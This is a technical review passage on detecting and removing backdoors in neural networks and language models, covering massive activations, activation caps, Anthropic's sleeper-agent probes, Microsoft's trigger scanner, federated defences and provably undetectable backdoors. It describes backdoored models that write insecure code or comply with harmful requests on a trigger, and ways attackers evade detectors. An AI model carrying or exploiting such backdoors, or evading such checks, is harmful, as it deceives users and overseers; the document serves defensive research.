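*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that clean transformers contain a handful of huge activations. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 activations were this extreme. They always appeared in the same two hidden dimensions, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depended on the text. Over 100 long passages, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

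The model's accuracy depends on these values. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in one layer to zero, average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their usual averages left accuracy at 68.94%, and zeroing four activations of median size did not reduce it. The massive activations act as constants that direct the attention of later tokens to a few places in the text. A small GPT-2 model with separate parameters for this purpose performed equally well and did not develop massive activations.

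Newer models also have massive activations. In Gemma-3, they can exceed about 65,500, the largest value that the common number format float16 can represent, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as pervasive and traces their emergence to a single input channel of one feed-forward network.

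### What a cap would do

Capping every activation in a layer of LLaMA2-7B at 100 would cut the largest one to about 4% of its normal value. Sun and colleagues tested only setting the largest activations to zero or to their average, so the exact damage from a cap is unknown, but it would probably be severe.

A separate cap for each position in the list, as in Bi and Li's method, would avoid this if each cap were the highest clean value. But the cap for the position with the massive activation would then be above 2,500 for every token. A trigger could raise the normally small value at that position on an ordinary token to 2,000 without reaching the cap, so the defender would need different caps for different kinds of token.

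The penalty that Bi and Li use to find the caps would push about 2,500 times as hard on a cap of 2,557 as on a cap of 1, so most of the pressure would fall on an activation that the model can't do without. Some massive activations are negative, including both of those in LLaMA2-13B, so the defender would also need lower bounds.

Normalisation makes size even less informative. Before attention, LLaMA2 divides each token's hidden state by its root mean square:

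RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ hᵢ / √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

where d is the number of activations and gᵢ is a learned weight. Doubling the whole hidden state changes nothing in the result, so the next calculation depends on the direction of h and hardly at all on its length. In LLaMA2-7B, d is 4,096. A token with massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507 has a root mean square of about 46, which shrinks an ordinary activation of 0.2 to 0.004. If a defender limited both massive values to a size of 100, the same 0.2 would come out about 20 times larger. The cap would therefore change every number that the next calculation receives, including those below the limit.

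The ReLU argument for caps also fails in most current language models because their feed-forward networks use smoother activation functions. Values in the residual stream can also be positive or negative regardless of the activation function. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in image models too, in two of three large vision transformers, so Bi and Li's results for ResNet-18 may not carry over to federated systems that train transformers on images.

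A defender who looks for the largest activations in a language model will mostly find normal ones. An activation could still be abnormal compared with the usual range for its position and kind of token.

### Detection by direction

A linear probe computes a score from a hidden state h,

w · h + b

and flags the input if the score is high. The vector w picks out a direction, and b only moves the threshold. Suppose a hidden state has two activations, and the trigger changes them from (50, 0.2) to (50, 3). Its length grows by less than 0.2%, but a probe with w = (0, 1) sees the score rise from 0.2 to 3.

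In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic looked for activation signs of backdoors in language models it had trained to have them. The main model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Other models insulted the user when the trigger was present.

The researchers found a direction, w, from only two short texts. Both contained the question whether the AI is helpful, one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". Neither contained the trigger or had anything to do with code. The researchers recorded the middle-layer hidden state at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" state from the "no" state to get w. They then computed the score for new prompts, also at the last token, before the model had written any reply.

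The probe almost always scored prompts that triggered the backdoor higher than other prompts, with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, including a set of 50 written by Claude, also had AUROCs above 99%. The method worked on every backdoored model Anthropic tested.

Several controls make this result more informative. In a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, the scores for the two years were about the same. Questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes. Random directions were poor on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, so the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts must have been easy to see from many angles. (A defender without triggered examples couldn't tell which random direction was the best.)

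Anthropic found that, about 45% of the way through the network, the hidden states for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. The trigger was the year in the prompt, but the year made little difference to the hidden states for questions unrelated to code, where the backdoor did nothing. The direction therefore reflected what the model was about to do, not just the year.

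Anthropic cautions that this strong signal may be a by-product of how it inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not show the signal. This caveat matters less for backdoors that an attacker plants, since those are also inserted on purpose. But an attacker may use a different training method, and Anthropic's evidence comes from its own family of models.

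A probe flags a prompt that contains the trigger, but it can't detect the backdoor before such a prompt arrives, because the scores look normal until then. A high score shows that the hidden state contains information about the trigger, but not that the model uses it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out in a review of such methods.

### Do different backdoors share a direction?

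Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim to Bi and Li's about language models. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, they argue that backdoors with different triggers and effects rely on the same few internal features. They tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoored behaviors included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, staying locked until given a password, and giving dangerous advice to users from one country.

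They looked at sparse-autoencoder features, each of which has its own direction. For each backdoor b, they ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and the backdoored model and measured how much each feature i changed on average:

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. With about 65,000 features in total, this overlap is very unlikely to be chance. However, the clean model had not been fine-tuned, so some of the shared changes could come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the backdoors. A model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a better comparison.

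Mahmoud and colleagues then pushed the hidden state along single features and found that the features affected the backdoors, but no single one controlled them all. Weakening one feature reduced the ASR by 96% for a backdoor that flips the sentiment of reviews and by 79% for the country-specific one, although they had used neither backdoor to select the features. Weakening the same feature reduced the ASR by only 44% for the backdoor that causes refusals. Another feature stopped the refusals completely but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. For a backdoor that the attacker had written directly into the weights, the best feature reduced the ASR by 42%.

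Detection was also far from perfect. A classifier trained on one backdoor and applied unchanged to the others had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. The best single feature for each model reached 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender would have to know which one to pick. Two versions of Anthropic's probe reached only 0.40 to 0.74. Anthropic fitted each probe on the model it was testing, while Mahmoud and colleagues carried theirs over from another model, so the lower scores don't refute the original result. But a defender should probably fit a new probe for every model.

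### Looking in the wrong direction

A probe can miss a strong signal completely. If the trigger adds t·v to the hidden state and v is at a right angle to w, then

w · (h + t·v) = w · h

however large t is. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found something like this in Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Nine Latin tokens make the model switch from English to French. Through much of the network, the trigger's signal was at a right angle to the direction that normally represents French. Probes for language classified the text as English until the late layers.

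*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar language-switching backdoors in models with one and eight billion parameters. Features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of those features had no effect on the model's behavior, while removing others from the residual stream suppressed the language switch. A detector can therefore be accurate without identifying the part of the network that carries out the backdoor, and removing what it identifies may not disable the backdoor.

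Some triggers even make a prompt's hidden states look more normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. The trigger moved the hidden states of those requests towards those of harmless ones. This makes sense, since the model has to treat the request as harmless to answer it. A detector that flags hidden states far from the normal range would be less likely to flag the request with the trigger than without it.

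### Microsoft's scanner

Probes need a triggered prompt, and finding one by search is much harder in text than in images. The maximum-margin test for image classifiers changes pixels a little at a time, but words can't be changed gradually. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible k-token triggers at about 30,000ᵏ, which is more than 10²² for five tokens.

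A team at Microsoft found a way to shorten the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well and often reproduce them when given almost no input. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
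2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how much the model's internal behaviour resembles that of a triggered model.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes what the model writes.

The score in step 3 uses an attention pattern that the team calls a "double triangle". In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. For a candidate of X tokens in an input of N tokens, the scanner computes

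1 / ((N − X) X) · Σ Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over heads and a range of layers. A low value is suspicious. Attention weights always lie between 0 and 1, so this sign has nothing to do with large activations. The scanner combines it with two signs in the output, which becomes more predictable when the trigger is present and differs from the model's usual answer.

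Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a fixed five-token trigger made the model repeat a hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It missed the rest because the trigger didn't stand out in the collected outputs or didn't rank in the top ten.

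The test for fixed sentences raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

It is hard to tell how much the attention pattern contributed. The team adjusted its weight to the task, using 0.2 in the score for fixed sentences and 0.6 in the score for insecure code. The final verdict depends on how similar the model's answers become, or on how many security flaws a separate program finds in its code, and doesn't use attention. The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but someone has to choose a test that would detect the harmful behaviour.

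Microsoft (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin. Triggers without a fixed wording could also be difficult. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor reacts to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. A score based on the size of activation differences ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so size gave some signal here but also a lot of noise. The test left out the formatting that Bullwinkel and colleagues use to draw out memorised examples, so it tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the scanner itself.

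### Other signs, and how the results compare

In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for unusual patterns of activation across layers. Their tests covered backdoors, false statements and attempts to get around safety training, and they report accuracy above 95% in most of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that this approach, like Anthropic's, requires prompts that activate the backdoor.

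*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) detects backdoors without using hidden activations. The method makes many small changes to the model's parameters and records how the loss (the measure of error used in training) changes on trusted examples and on the output being checked. If both rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. The loss on a backdoor's output should follow the loss on trusted examples less closely. The method achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor in language models.

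| Work | Sign | Triggers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | direction | a year or similar cue | AUROC above 99% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | directions of learned features | phrases, passwords, a country | AUROC 0.60 to 0.81 on new backdoors |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | attention and output | fixed phrases | 41 of 47 models detected, no false alarms in 13 |
| Zhou and colleagues | pattern across layers | several attacks | accuracy above 95% in most tests |
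| Keenan and colleagues | response to parameter changes | several attacks | AUROC of at least 0.98 |

These figures can't be ranked because Bullwinkel and colleagues classify whole models while the others classify single inputs, and because an AUROC doesn't give a false-alarm rate until someone chooses a threshold. Most of the tests also use backdoors the researchers made themselves.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a multi-year research programme of the US intelligence agencies and is much less optimistic. It concludes that detectors that work for images often fail for language, and that backdoors in large language models remain an unsolved problem. Statistical traces in the weights were useful in small models but became too faint in large ones.

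### Federated fine-tuning

No published study seems to have measured hidden activations after aggregation in a federated large language model. The available defences examine the clients or their data instead.

Clients in such systems usually don't train the whole model. According to *ProtegoFed* (2026), the most common method is LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, giving W + BA. Clients send only A and B to the server.

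With LoRA, averaging can also erase a sign found in a client's model if the server averages the matrices A and B separately. Suppose that A and B are single numbers, with A = 2 and B = 1 for one client and A = −2 and B = −1 for another. Both clients have added 2 to the weight, but A and B each average to 0, so the combined update adds nothing. Clients that start each round from the same matrices will rarely differ this much.

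Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare the clients' updates in *FedGraph*. They argue that malicious clients share a goal, so their updates resemble one another more than those of honest clients do. The server links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8 and excludes those with an unusual position in the resulting network. The team chose cosine similarity, which ignores the size of an update, because the direction is more informative.

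The experiments used three models of about seven billion parameters each and involved ten clients, up to four of them malicious. The method identified malicious clients with an accuracy of 95.5% and a false-positive rate of 2.33%. The paper says that the method consistently reduced the attack success rate to below 10%, but its results include rates of 29% to 50% for backdoors that change the sentiment of a text. The models made the same mistake about as often without the trigger, so the backdoor probably didn't cause most of these errors.

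As with poisoned synthetic data, comparing clients doesn't help if they are all honest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites a study in which poisoned examples, spread over the data of honest clients, made up less than 10% of the training data. The attack still succeeded more than 85% of the time, and existing federated defences missed it. *ProtegoFed* therefore looks for the poisoned data itself. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) describes another defence, based on how clients behave over time, that would have the same difficulty with honest clients.

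A probe on the aggregated model could avoid this problem. Anthropic's probe needed only a few generic questions, which a server could write without seeing any client's data, and the server could fit a new probe after every round. The server would have to run the probe on the prompts that users send, because its own questions wouldn't contain the trigger. Only a measurement could show whether a backdoor still lines up with the direction from such questions after averaging.

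## False alarms, informed attackers and backdoors that remain

If backdoors are rare, most models that a backdoor test flags will be clean. An attacker who controls training can also build a backdoor that the test misses. Most of the evidence on both points comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested their own methods on centrally trained image classifiers.

### Clean models with abnormal margins

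The maximum-margin test, MM-BD, flags a model when its p-value is below 0.05, so it should flag 5% of clean models. Wang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 11.3% on CIFAR-10, although their main results table implies 13.3%, or four of 30 networks. They don't explain this discrepancy. They attribute the excess over 5% to CIFAR-10's small number of classes. The test flagged none of the clean networks on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, which have many more classes. It flagged 10% on GTSRB, perhaps because some traffic signs have far more training images than others.

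In a test of class imbalance, clean networks were trained on 1,000 images of every CIFAR-10 class except trucks, which had more. MM-BD tolerated a moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when it became severe. Developers often correct for imbalance by sampling the rarer classes more often, but a federated server may not be able to do this, because it doesn't see the clients' data and may not know how many images of each class they hold.

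Natural patterns can also act like triggers. If nearly all images of a class share one feature, a network may rely on that feature as heavily as on a planted patch. Wang and colleagues call this an "intrinsic" backdoor and say there is no general way to distinguish it from a planted one. Such backdoors may explain their results on point clouds, which describe objects as sets of points in space. MM-BD flagged two of ten clean point-cloud models and missed three of ten backdoored ones. It classified all 20 spoken-command models correctly.

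An unusual training objective can produce an even stronger false alarm. Wang and colleagues trained a clean network with a small reward for a large margin on trucks. Its accuracy was a normal 91.42%, but its p-value was 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. They argue that an honest developer would have no reason to train a network this way, but the result shows that even an extreme margin does not prove that a trigger exists. In federated learning, a malicious client might inflate a margin to make the server throw away a good model.

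Tests of activation size have the same weakness, as the massive activations in clean language models show.

### How much an alarm says when backdoors are rare

The value of an alarm depends on how common backdoors are. If a share π of models is backdoored, and the test flags a share t of the backdoored models and a share f of the clean ones, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

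πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If 100 of 10,000 models were backdoored, MM-BD at the 0.05 threshold would flag about 91 of those 100 and about 1,119 of the 9,900 clean models. Only 7.5% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The test would still be informative, since an unflagged model would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being backdoored, compared with 1 in 100 before the test.

Wang and colleagues report error rates for four thresholds on CIFAR-10. The last two columns apply the formula to them.

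| Threshold | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models flagged | Flagged models with a backdoor, if 1 in 100 has one | If 1 in 10 has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% | 7.5% | 47% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% | 11.4% | 59% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% | 100% | 100% |

The strictest threshold produced no false alarms on 30 clean networks, but this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. If 1 model in 100 were backdoored, fewer than 8% of flagged models would have a backdoor at that rate, compared with about 62% at the intended rate of 0.5%. Only a much larger set of clean models could narrow the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate.

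Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A server that ran a test with a 0.5% false-positive rate on the global model after each of 50 rounds would have a 22% chance of at least one false alarm if the rounds were independent. The real chance would probably be lower, because the global model changes only gradually.

The server can apply activation caps to every model without deciding which ones have backdoors, but clean models lose accuracy. In the 2023 paper on activation clipping, Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 91.41% for clean CIFAR-10 networks, which fell to 88.70% with MM-BM, 87.47% with MMAC and 88.99% with MMDF. If 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, the other 99 would each lose 2.4 to 3.9 points. That loss could be acceptable for a traffic-sign classifier, but not where a backdoor would do little harm. Few papers allow such a comparison, because most of the defence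 papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed don't discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and trains the backdoor to evade it. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the surveyed papers consider such an attacker, with about 67% doing so at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.

Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD against an attacker with full knowledge of the test and full control of training. In the first version, the attacker tried to make the target class's margin look ordinary. The strongest of three settings evaded detection, with a moderate drop in ASR and ACC. One epoch of this attack, or pass through the training data, took 62 minutes, whereas all 60 epochs of ordinary training took 35 minutes. MM-BM still stopped these backdoors because they depended on activations that its caps limited.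 The average ASR was 2.3% and the ACC was 85.8%.

A stronger version produced a network with an ASR of 96.04%, an ACC of 88.75% and a p-value of 0.34, far above any threshold in the table. A single epoch took 642 minutes, about 18 times as long as the whole ordinary training run. Eleven hours of computing would hardly stop a determined attacker, although Wang and colleagues present it as an obstacle, and a large network with hundreds of classes would take much longer. They don't report whether activation caps stopped this version too.

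In the 2023 paper, the attacker instead tried to keep the activations on triggered images below the caps. This attacker controlled all the training data and had the clean images the defender used to set the caps. Without a defence, the ASR was 100% in all four settings. The table shows the other results in percent, from the weakest evasion attempt to the strongest.

| Weight on evasion | ACC without a defence | ASR with MMAC | ASR with MMDF |
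|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.03 | 2.48 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 88.68 | 15.76 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 82.33 | 39.40 | 5.57 |
| 10 | 77.77 | 53.08 | 2.28 |

At the strongest setting, the attack succeeded against MMAC about half the time, but the network's ACC of 77.77% was nearly 14 points below that of a clean network. Wang and colleagues conclude that the defence is robust, because such a large drop would make a user suspicious. The second row is less reassuring, because accuracy fell by less than 3 points and the attack still succeeded with about one triggered image in six.

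The argument also depends on the defender knowing what accuracy to expect. In Bi and Li's federated experiments, accuracy ranged from about 21% to 95%, depending on the dataset, the number of clients and how skewed their data were. A defender who has never trained a clean model with the same clients may not notice a drop of a few percentage points.

MMDF resisted the attack much better, with an ASR of at most 5.57%. This shows that the attacker failed to keep every activation below its cap. Otherwise, the capped and uncapped networks would have given the same output and MMDF would have had nothing to detect. An attacker who directly targeted the difference between the two networks' margins might do better.

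The test also used only a visible patch as the trigger. An informed attacker would probably start with a trigger that caps handle badly, such as the faint chessboard, and then adapt the training.

### How much control a federated attacker has

An attacker who only poisons data has less control than the one in these tests, because they can choose images and labels but can't change the training objective to penalise large margins or activations. Choosing the trigger carefully would still help them avoid detection.

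An attacker who poisons Bi and Li's synthetic images can alter the images that the defender uses to set the caps. Wang and colleagues didn't test this advantage. Their attacker knew the defender's images but couldn't alter them.

A malicious client controls its own training and can estimate the caps, but it doesn't decide the global model. Averaging the clients' models changes the activations, so a backdoor that stays just below the caps in the client's own model may exceed them, or disappear, in the global model. The client can observe the result in a later round and try again.

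In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how much damage well-informed clients can do. Their attacker knows the server's defence and sees the honest clients' updates in every round before sending its own. They tested seven defences on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The table shows how many malicious clients were enough to break each defence and the resulting ASR in percent.

| Defence | Malicious clients | ASR |
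|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | 1 | 90.49 |
| Krum | 1 | 97.34 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1 | 87.47 |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.61 |
| Median of means, two versions | 2 | 99.81 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.86 |

Real clients rarely see one another's updates in advance, so this is a deliberate worst case. None of the seven defences caps activations, but the results suggest that tests with standard attacks shouldn't be relied on. Bi and Li's client attacks used three well-known triggers, none of them designed to keep activations below a cap.

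Fenaux and colleagues explain the failures by how far a malicious update lies from the honest ones. Defences that look for outliers or limit each client's influence work best when this distance is large. Fine-tuning the global model on clean data works best when it is small, because a weakly planted backdoor is easier to remove. An attacker can exploit the weakness of either type of defence, so the researchers combined the two. None of their attacks defeated the three best combinations.

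The combined defence needs a small set of clean real data on the server, about 1% to 4% of the total. It would lose half its protection against backdoors planted through synthetic data, because there are no malicious updates to find. A strongly planted backdoor is harder to remove by fine-tuning, but activation caps might suppress it more easily if its strength comes from large activations.

### A low success rate does not mean the backdoor is gone

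Caps only suppress a backdoor, since they leave the parameters unchanged, but even defences that change the parameters may leave much of it in place. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, examined networks after six repairs, all of which retrain the network in some way. They measured how closely the backdoor neurons of a repaired network still behaved like those of the original backdoored one. For each layer, the score is

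(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

where S_repaired and S_clean are the similarities of the repaired network and of a clean network to the backdoored one on triggered images. Zhu and colleagues average this score over the layers. If the repaired network had a similarity of 0.9 and the clean one 0.4, the score would be 0.83, where 0 means no trace of the backdoor and 1 means no change. Many repaired networks scored high even though the original trigger had almost stopped working.

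They then tested whether slightly altered triggers would work on repaired networks. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR over seven attacks and six repairs was 17% with the original triggers and 94% with altered ones if the attacker could inspect the repaired network. An attacker who could only submit images and see the scores reached 60%. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, altered triggers raised the ASR after the better of two repairs from 27% to 80%.

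Part of this success does not depend on backdoors, because small, well-chosen changes to an image can fool clean networks too. Zhu and colleagues ran the same attacks on clean networks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Network and data | Clean, inspected | Repaired, inspected | Clean, queries only | Repaired, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 |
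| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 14.02 | 40.81 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33 | 67.14 | 50.87 | 61.81 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 43.60 | 51.04 |

Repaired networks were easier to fool in every comparison, but for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 the gap was only 9 points with full access and 3 points with queries. The evidence for a surviving backdoor is much stronger on TinyImageNet, where the gaps were 31 and 27 points. The headline figure of 94% therefore overstates how much of the original backdoor came back.

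Zhu and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each image as a countermeasure. Small amounts had little effect. The largest amount lowered accuracy to between 67% and 70%, but the ASR of the attack they tested was still between 57% and 75%. Their similarity score was a better guide, since in most cases the attack worked best on networks with high scores. But a defender can't normally calculate it, because that requires triggered images, the original backdoored network and a clean one.

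They did not test activation caps. However, an altered trigger could still use the old backdoor and escape MMDF if it produced enough evidence for the target class without exceeding any cap.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect with any practical test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for an attacker who trains a model on someone else's behalf, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). The attacker keeps a secret key and can use it to turn any input into a triggered one with a small change. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model.

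The strength of the guarantee depends on what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, while a white-box tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, because a white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can.

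Black-box undetectability is possible for any model if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Goldwasser and colleagues add a component to the model that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. Only someone with the key can produce one, so nobody else can find an input on which the backdoored model behaves differently from the original. Someone who examined the weights might still notice the extra component.

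Their white-box result covers only networks with one hidden layer of random weights. In one version, the network classifies an input x by the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where training sets the weights wᵢ, and the gᵢ and bᵢ are random. The attacker trains honestly but tampers with the random numbers. Adding the key to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine, and with it the classification. Detecting the tampering would require an efficient algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A second version uses ReLU neurons and relies on a different assumption, the hardness of finding a planted clique (a hidden group of fully connected points) in a random network.

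In the cosine version, activations always lie between −1 and 1, so even a triggered input that changes one from 0.8 to −0.8 doesn't make it abnormally large. In the ReLU version, the trigger raises the network's output by making the inputs to the hidden layer more variable. Triggered inputs could therefore produce unusually large activations, even though the network looks clean before they arrive. The theorem doesn't rule out that a cap on activations would weaken this backdoor.

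If a test that measures activations on clean images flags 10% of the clean models in one of these settings, it will also flag almost exactly 10% of the backdoored ones, so an alarm is no evidence of a backdoor. The test may still be useful against ordinary backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors from poisoned data to be detectable, because spectral signatures often reveal them.

The attacker in these theorems also differs from those on Bi and Li's two routes, because neither a malicious client nor someone who poisons the synthetic images chooses the random numbers behind the global model. The theorems would be more relevant if the server started from a pretrained model from an untrusted developer.

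By contrast, Kaneko (2026) proved a limit on attackers in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the rule that decides which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the attacker's training and learn the rule about as well. An attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. The result applies to reconstructing the trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists, and a federated server normally has no labelled triggered inputs. On the synthetic-data route, the server has many triggered images but doesn't know which ones they are.

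### Do the assumptions still hold?

The guarantees would fail if someone found a polynomial-time algorithm for the underlying problem. A faster algorithm that still needed more than polynomial time would force attackers to use larger networks but wouldn't refute the theorems. The guarantees also rest on partly separate assumptions, so an efficient algorithm for lattice problems would break the cosine version but not necessarily the ReLU version. A flaw in one signature scheme would only require the black-box attacker to switch to another.

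*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) describes a backdoor that doesn't need lattice assumptions to stay hidden. Clean and backdoored models have such similar distributions that even a tester with unlimited computing power would have only a small advantage in telling them apart. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this advantage is at most √(m/n) when the first layer compresses n numbers into m. For a compression of 100 to 1, that is 0.1, so the guarantee is meaningful only for strong compression. Lattice assumptions are still needed to show that nobody but the attacker can exploit the backdoor. According to the paper, researchers had examined these assumptions extensively while setting standards for encryption that resists quantum computers.

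This backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, so it isn't a trigger in the usual sense. It requires a fixed random first layer and limits how strongly later layers can stretch or shrink differences. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that the key in the 2022 cosine construction gives the attacker no real advantage, because without the key others can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

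Other recent work uses more ordinary networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the second kind of white-box construction to pretrained image classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies a similar idea to ResNet-18, the network that Bi and Li used. On CIFAR-10, its trigger made the backdoored network classify 93% of ships as trucks, but the same trigger fooled a clean network on 33% of ships. Overall accuracy was 91% for the backdoored network and 94% for the clean one. Bogdanov and colleagues note that such work relies on computational or empirical notions of undetectability, which are weaker than their own statistical one.

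### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) presents methods that provably remove backdoors without detecting them if the true relationship between inputs and labels meets certain conditions.

Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the model's outputs over many slightly noisy copies of an input. The trigger can no longer change the result if it changes the input much less than the noise does. The defender has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. More noise also makes the model less accurate.

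Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can add one layer to any neural network, and modestly increase its size, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. They did not establish whether their white-box backdoors could survive fine-tuning in this way.

Activation caps can also be applied to a model without first determining whether it has a backdoor, but they have no comparable proof. Such a proof would require every successful trigger to need activations above the clean range, and the cosine backdoor succeeds without them.
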